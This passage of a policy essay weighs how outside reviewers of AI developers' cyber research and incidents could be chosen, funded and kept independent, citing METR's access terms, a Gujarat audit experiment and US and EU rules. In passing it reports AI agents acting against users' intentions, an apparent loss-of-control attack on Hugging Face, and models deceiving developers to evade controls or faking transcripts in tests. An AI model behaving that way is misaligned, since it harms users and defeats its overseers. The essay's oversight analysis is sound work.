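Very little of this work deals directly with cyber-capability research. Alignment and monitoring matter for accidents, since a better monitor might have caught the attack on Hugging Face early. But none of the four assessors has been publicly assigned to check whether the flaws a model reports are real, how many searches failed before one succeeded, or what resources an attack on a cipher would require. METR's September review of Claude Opus 5.5 concerned the model's ability to speed up AI research. The accord mentions cybersecurity, so an auditor could examine these questions, but it would need different specialists. The four organisations study model behaviour, and hiring them wouldn't have helped anyone judge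 the lattice papers.

### When the reviewer funds itself

Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic chooses the reviewer but pays no fee. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

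UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

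These terms followed a dispute. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports. METR could probably hold out for better terms because it is well known and doesn't need a fee, but a new firm that depends on the contract has much less bargaining power.

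METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A reviewer funded by donations doesn't have to please a client, but readers need to know who the donors are and what else they own.

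The main weakness of self-funding is that the reviewer still needs an invitation. The host can also withhold findings, as in the November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

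That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the material doesn't obviously fit the categories Anthropic named in October. McCandlish said the November work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded arrangement. METR's first report under the October terms will be a better test of how narrow the redaction right is.

### When experts organise themselves

When experts volunteer as reviewers, no company can pick them. Apon and Saarinen, who found the gap in the June attack on HAWK, had no client to please. Volunteer review works well when the evidence is public and a few days of skilled work can settle the question.

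Volunteers can't demand evidence, however, so CIRG could do nothing about the encryption weaknesses that companies reported only to governments. Volunteers also choose work that interests them. Someone will probably examine a new attack on a famous cipher within hours, but few people would read 400 dull reports of possible software flaws without being paid. A self-appointed group can have conflicts of interest too, and nobody outside it can make its members declare them.

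### When someone else appoints the reviewer

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

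Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and they randomly placed 233 of them in the new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of those 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff later repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot and dust). The repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Many of the false reports gave values just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as acceptable. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants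 in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed compared with central payment or repeat checks. Pollution audits also require less specialised expertise than cyber reviews. Any competent auditor can measure a chimney's emissions, so assigning one at random does little harm. But perhaps only a few dozen people can properly judge a new attack on structured lattices, and a random choice from a list of general security experts would often produce someone who can't. False pollution readings are also easier to detect, because a second measurement shows fairly clearly whether the auditor's number was wrong, while no instrument can check a reviewer's judgement that a finding is important. Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant for a bad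 reading, whereas there is usually nobody who can punish an AI developer for an unfavourable review.

Parts of the design would still transfer. An appointing body could keep a list of specialists for each kind of question and choose by lot among those without a serious conflict. Developers could pay into a common fund at a fixed rate, so that no reviewer's income depended on a particular company. For work that comes in large batches, such as the reports of software flaws that Anthropic's contractors checked, the body could have a second team recheck a random sample. If a tenth of a contractor's approvals were wrong, rechecking 20 would find at least one mistake 88% of the time. The greater benefit is probably that contractors would check more carefully if they knew this beforehand.

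No such body exists for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. It would be a nonprofit with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also propose public disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

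They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far an audit relied on the developer's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally. Level 2 requires more access to private information and covers the whole company, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. With similar labels, readers of cyber reviews could see whether a reviewer had checked a company's records or only read its summary.

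Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. The analogy with accounting is also imperfect because public companies still choose and pay their own accountants, with some supervision from the board. An inspector of auditors would therefore provide something like Gujarat's repeat checks, but not random assignment or central payment unless lawmakers added them.

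The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, raises the same question. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. An independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety measures keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, says the government would license competing organisations to do this work and could revoke the licences of those that did it poorly. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

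If developers can choose among the licensed organisations, as a competitive market suggests, the organisations may compete to please them as well as to be accurate. The threat of losing a licence discourages this only if the government discovers bad audits, which in Gujarat required repeat measurements.

### When a government does the review itself

A government agency can keep secrets, bring its own tests, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview, and act on what it finds. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (CGTN, 2026). When research concerns a weakness in widely used encryption, government review may be the only kind a developer can safely offer at first.

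The main weakness is that a government has interests of its own, such as the NSA's in intercepting foreign messages. Political changes can also weaken the review. In May, Trump cancelled a planned signing of the June order because he disliked the text and feared getting in the way of the US lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller developers resent the secrecy of the government's rules for reviewing models, Nolan reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). A small company can't prepare for a test without knowing its standards, while a large one can at least ask the officials it meets regularly.

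### What the laws and codes require

No law in the United States requires a developer to submit its cyber-capability research to an outside reviewer. The EU comes closer with a voluntary code that most leading developers have signed.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Deadline for incident reports | Qualifications of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | None |
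| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Optional | 72 hours | None |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expertise, technical skill, information security and a promise of confidentiality |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Optional | None | Registration and independence rules, plus an optional state credential |

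SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. This protection may help reviewers more than any of the law's clauses about evaluators, because employees know what a company has left out of the files it hands over.

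SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether faked transcripts in a hacking test meet those conditions. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

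From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline, requiring large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

The EU Code of Practice goes furthest on outside evaluators. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already been fully assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must know the field, have experience of testing models, protect information properly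 and agree to keep commercial secrets. The requirement to protect information doesn't cover the ability to contain a model, which is where Irregular failed.

The signatory still chooses its evaluator under the Code, and the quality of the evaluation depends heavily on what the evaluator is allowed to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Signatories have five days to send the European Commission a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. As with the other rules, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement.

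California's two newer laws regulate auditors instead of developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limits. The rule on interests might well exclude a consulting company with a large business built on the developer's models, if the regulator applied it strictly.

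SB 813 adds an optional state credential for organisations that show expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer that commissions an audit under the law can cite it in its defence if someone sues over harm caused by its model, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives developers a reason to buy audits and to prefer favourable ones. Newsom went further in his order, asking whether the state should require large developers to host one of these organisations permanently. The state agency's recommendations were due by 16 November.

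Neither California law would necessarily cover a cryptographer who checks a forged signature for Alder, the imaginary developer introduced earlier. The cryptographer would be checking a scientific claim, but the registration rules are about controls required by law.

### Who should investigate accidents

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of cases in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had documented 44 such cases in its report on February and March 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and whether the agents deceived anyone. They should then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove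 it.

METR suggests access to the models, their training data and the staff. It also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would give strong evidence about the cause, but would be very expensive for a large model. The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry excluded questions about training.

METR's proposal relies on companies to cooperate, whereas a judge in a lawsuit can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case might answer questions that METR and Redwood were not allowed to ask, but lawyers would choose their questions to win, and a settlement could keep the records private. An investigating agency with similar powers and a duty to publish, like those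 that examine air crashes, would be more useful to other developers, who need to know what to change.

### Scarce experts, leaks, delay and capture

The strictest independence rules could leave nobody to do the reviews. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with its reading. Banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners. The shortage is worse in cryptography, because the best reviewers of a scheme are often the people who designed it or a competing scheme.

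A lack of money causes some of this shortage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a workable business model, and a common fund that developers pay into would be one. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that several organisations share an audit when none has all the expertise it needs. When every specialist has a stake, the appointing body can declare the stakes and choose people with opposing interests. For research on lattices, a panel with one designer of ML-KEM and one advocate of unstructured schemes would be more convincing than a panel of outsiders who understood neither.

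Developers fear that reviewers will carry secrets to rivals. According to the Reuters report, developers have discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would be difficult because experts are scarce, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) describes a less drastic method. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Giving reviewers company computers on company premises also keeps files from leaving.

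When the secret is a working attack, criminals and spies are a bigger worry than the developer's rivals. METR reported that in May 2026 hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began a sustained campaign against it and systematically probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An appointing body should therefore send a dangerous finding to only two or three people, on isolated machines. This risk is a good reason to limit the number of reviewers, but not to let the developer choose them.

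Review also takes time, and delay can be dangerous when a flaw needs repair. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one that gives the public the basic facts. The repair doesn't have to wait for the review, because a developer can report a flaw on the first day to those who can fix it, while reviewers check the claim it will later make public. Most of the delay in appointing reviewers comes from finding people, vetting them and negotiating terms, which an appointing body could do before there is anything to review. The METR and Redwood inquiry began within two weeks of OpenAI's discovery, even though the parties had to negotiate its terms from scratch. A standing panel with agreed terms could presumably begin within days.

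An appointing body could itself come under the industry's influence, because its staff would need to understand AI, and many would come from AI companies and some would hope to return. Cooling-off periods reduce this problem but make recruitment harder. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, and a single appointing body would concentrate control in that way. Politicians could capture it as well. Choosing reviewers by lot from a published list would make it harder for an official to get a particular result, but somebody would still have to decide who goes on the list, and the administration that dismissed Moussouris as a partisan would have wanted a say in that decision.
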